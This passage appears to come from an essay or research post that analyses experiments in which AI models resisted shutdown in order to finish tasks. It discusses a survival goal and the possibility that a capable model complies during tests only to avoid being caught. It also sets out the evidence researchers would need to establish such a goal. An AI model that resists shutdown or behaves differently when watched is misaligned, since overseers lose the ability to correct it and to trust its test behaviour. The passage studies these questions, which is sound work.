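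A model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing roughly what the pi machine would do. But the pi machine wouldn't stop resisting because someone explained the request more clearly, as some of these models did, so at least some of them were probably unsure which instruction took priority. Defenders can reply that a capable system with a lasting goal of survival might comply in a test to avoid being caught. That is possible, so compliance in a test can't rule out such a goal. To find evidence for one, researchers would have to show that a model resists even when it understands the request, across tasks with different goals, and even when resisting makes it do worse at the task.
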